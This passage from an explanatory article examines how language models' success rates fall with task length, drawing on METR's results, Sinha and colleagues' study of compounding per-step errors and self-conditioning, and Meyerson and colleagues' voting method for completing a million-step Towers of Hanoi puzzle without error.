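A comparison over time also depends on which version of a model was tested. Alexander Barry, who wrote METR's note on modelling choices, points out that the institute's original results for Claude Mythos Preview came from an early version. That version seems to have been notably less capable than the one Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026.

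### Repeating the same step

Sinha and colleagues came closer to the conditions of the product rule by making every step the same. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge or plan, so longer versions of the task differed only in the number of steps.

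The tested models came from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, and had between 4 and 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Its result implies an average failure rate of at least 4.5% per turn (own arithmetic), far above its first-turn rate.

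Accuracy per step therefore fell as the turns accumulated, even though an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later turns wrong. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model correctly updated its previous total. To find the cause of the decline, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy was lower than on the first turn even when the history was entirely correct, so the length of the text was part of the problem. It fell further as they added errors, an effect they call self-conditioning because the model becomes more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own.

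Larger models completed many more turns, and the gains did not appear to shrink as model size increased. But size helped with only one of the two causes of declining accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. This second effect, called self-conditioning, disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering. These models don't see their earlier reasoning in later turns and don't refer back to their old answers, which may be why old errors don't lower their accuracy.

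A failure rate that rises during the task makes the curve of success against task length steeper. If the rate rose in proportion to the number of steps already taken, the 80% length would be 0.57 of the 50% length, compared with 0.32 for a constant rate (own arithmetic). Self-conditioning raises the failure rate during a task, so it can't explain METR's shallow curves, though it would fit Zhao's results. Differences between tasks could outweigh its effect in METR's averages.

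Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps a model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning first, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. Among models that did reason, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the failure rate per step were constant, GPT-5 would make about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in 2,000 (own arithmetic). These models date from 2025, and adding numbers is a relatively easy task because a model can group them in any order.

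Sinha and colleagues' measure of task success gives no credit for repairing a mistake, but an agent can reduce its failures by checking each step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with a puzzle called Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. Their system asks a language model for each move separately and repeats the question until one answer is $v$ votes ahead of every other. If the attempts are independent and there is only one tempting wrong answer, a step with success rate $p$ succeeds after voting with probability

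$$\frac{p^v}{p^v+(1-p)^v}$$

Requiring a lead of $v$ votes multiplies the step's logit, and therefore the rate α, by $v$. The number of steps completed half the time then grows with training compute as $C^{v\alpha}$ instead of $C^{\alpha}$. For a puzzle with just over a million moves and a model that gets 99% of them right, a lead of three votes would give a 34% chance of no errors, and a lead of four would give 99% (own arithmetic). Meyerson and colleagues' system completed a puzzle of that length without a mistake.

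The calculation depends on errors being independent between attempts. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a step most of the time, voting makes that answer more likely to win. Meyerson and colleagues tried to limit such shared errors by discarding responses with warning signs, such as bad formatting. Their puzzle also divides naturally into small moves, whereas anyone using voting on METR's longer tasks would first have to work out the steps.
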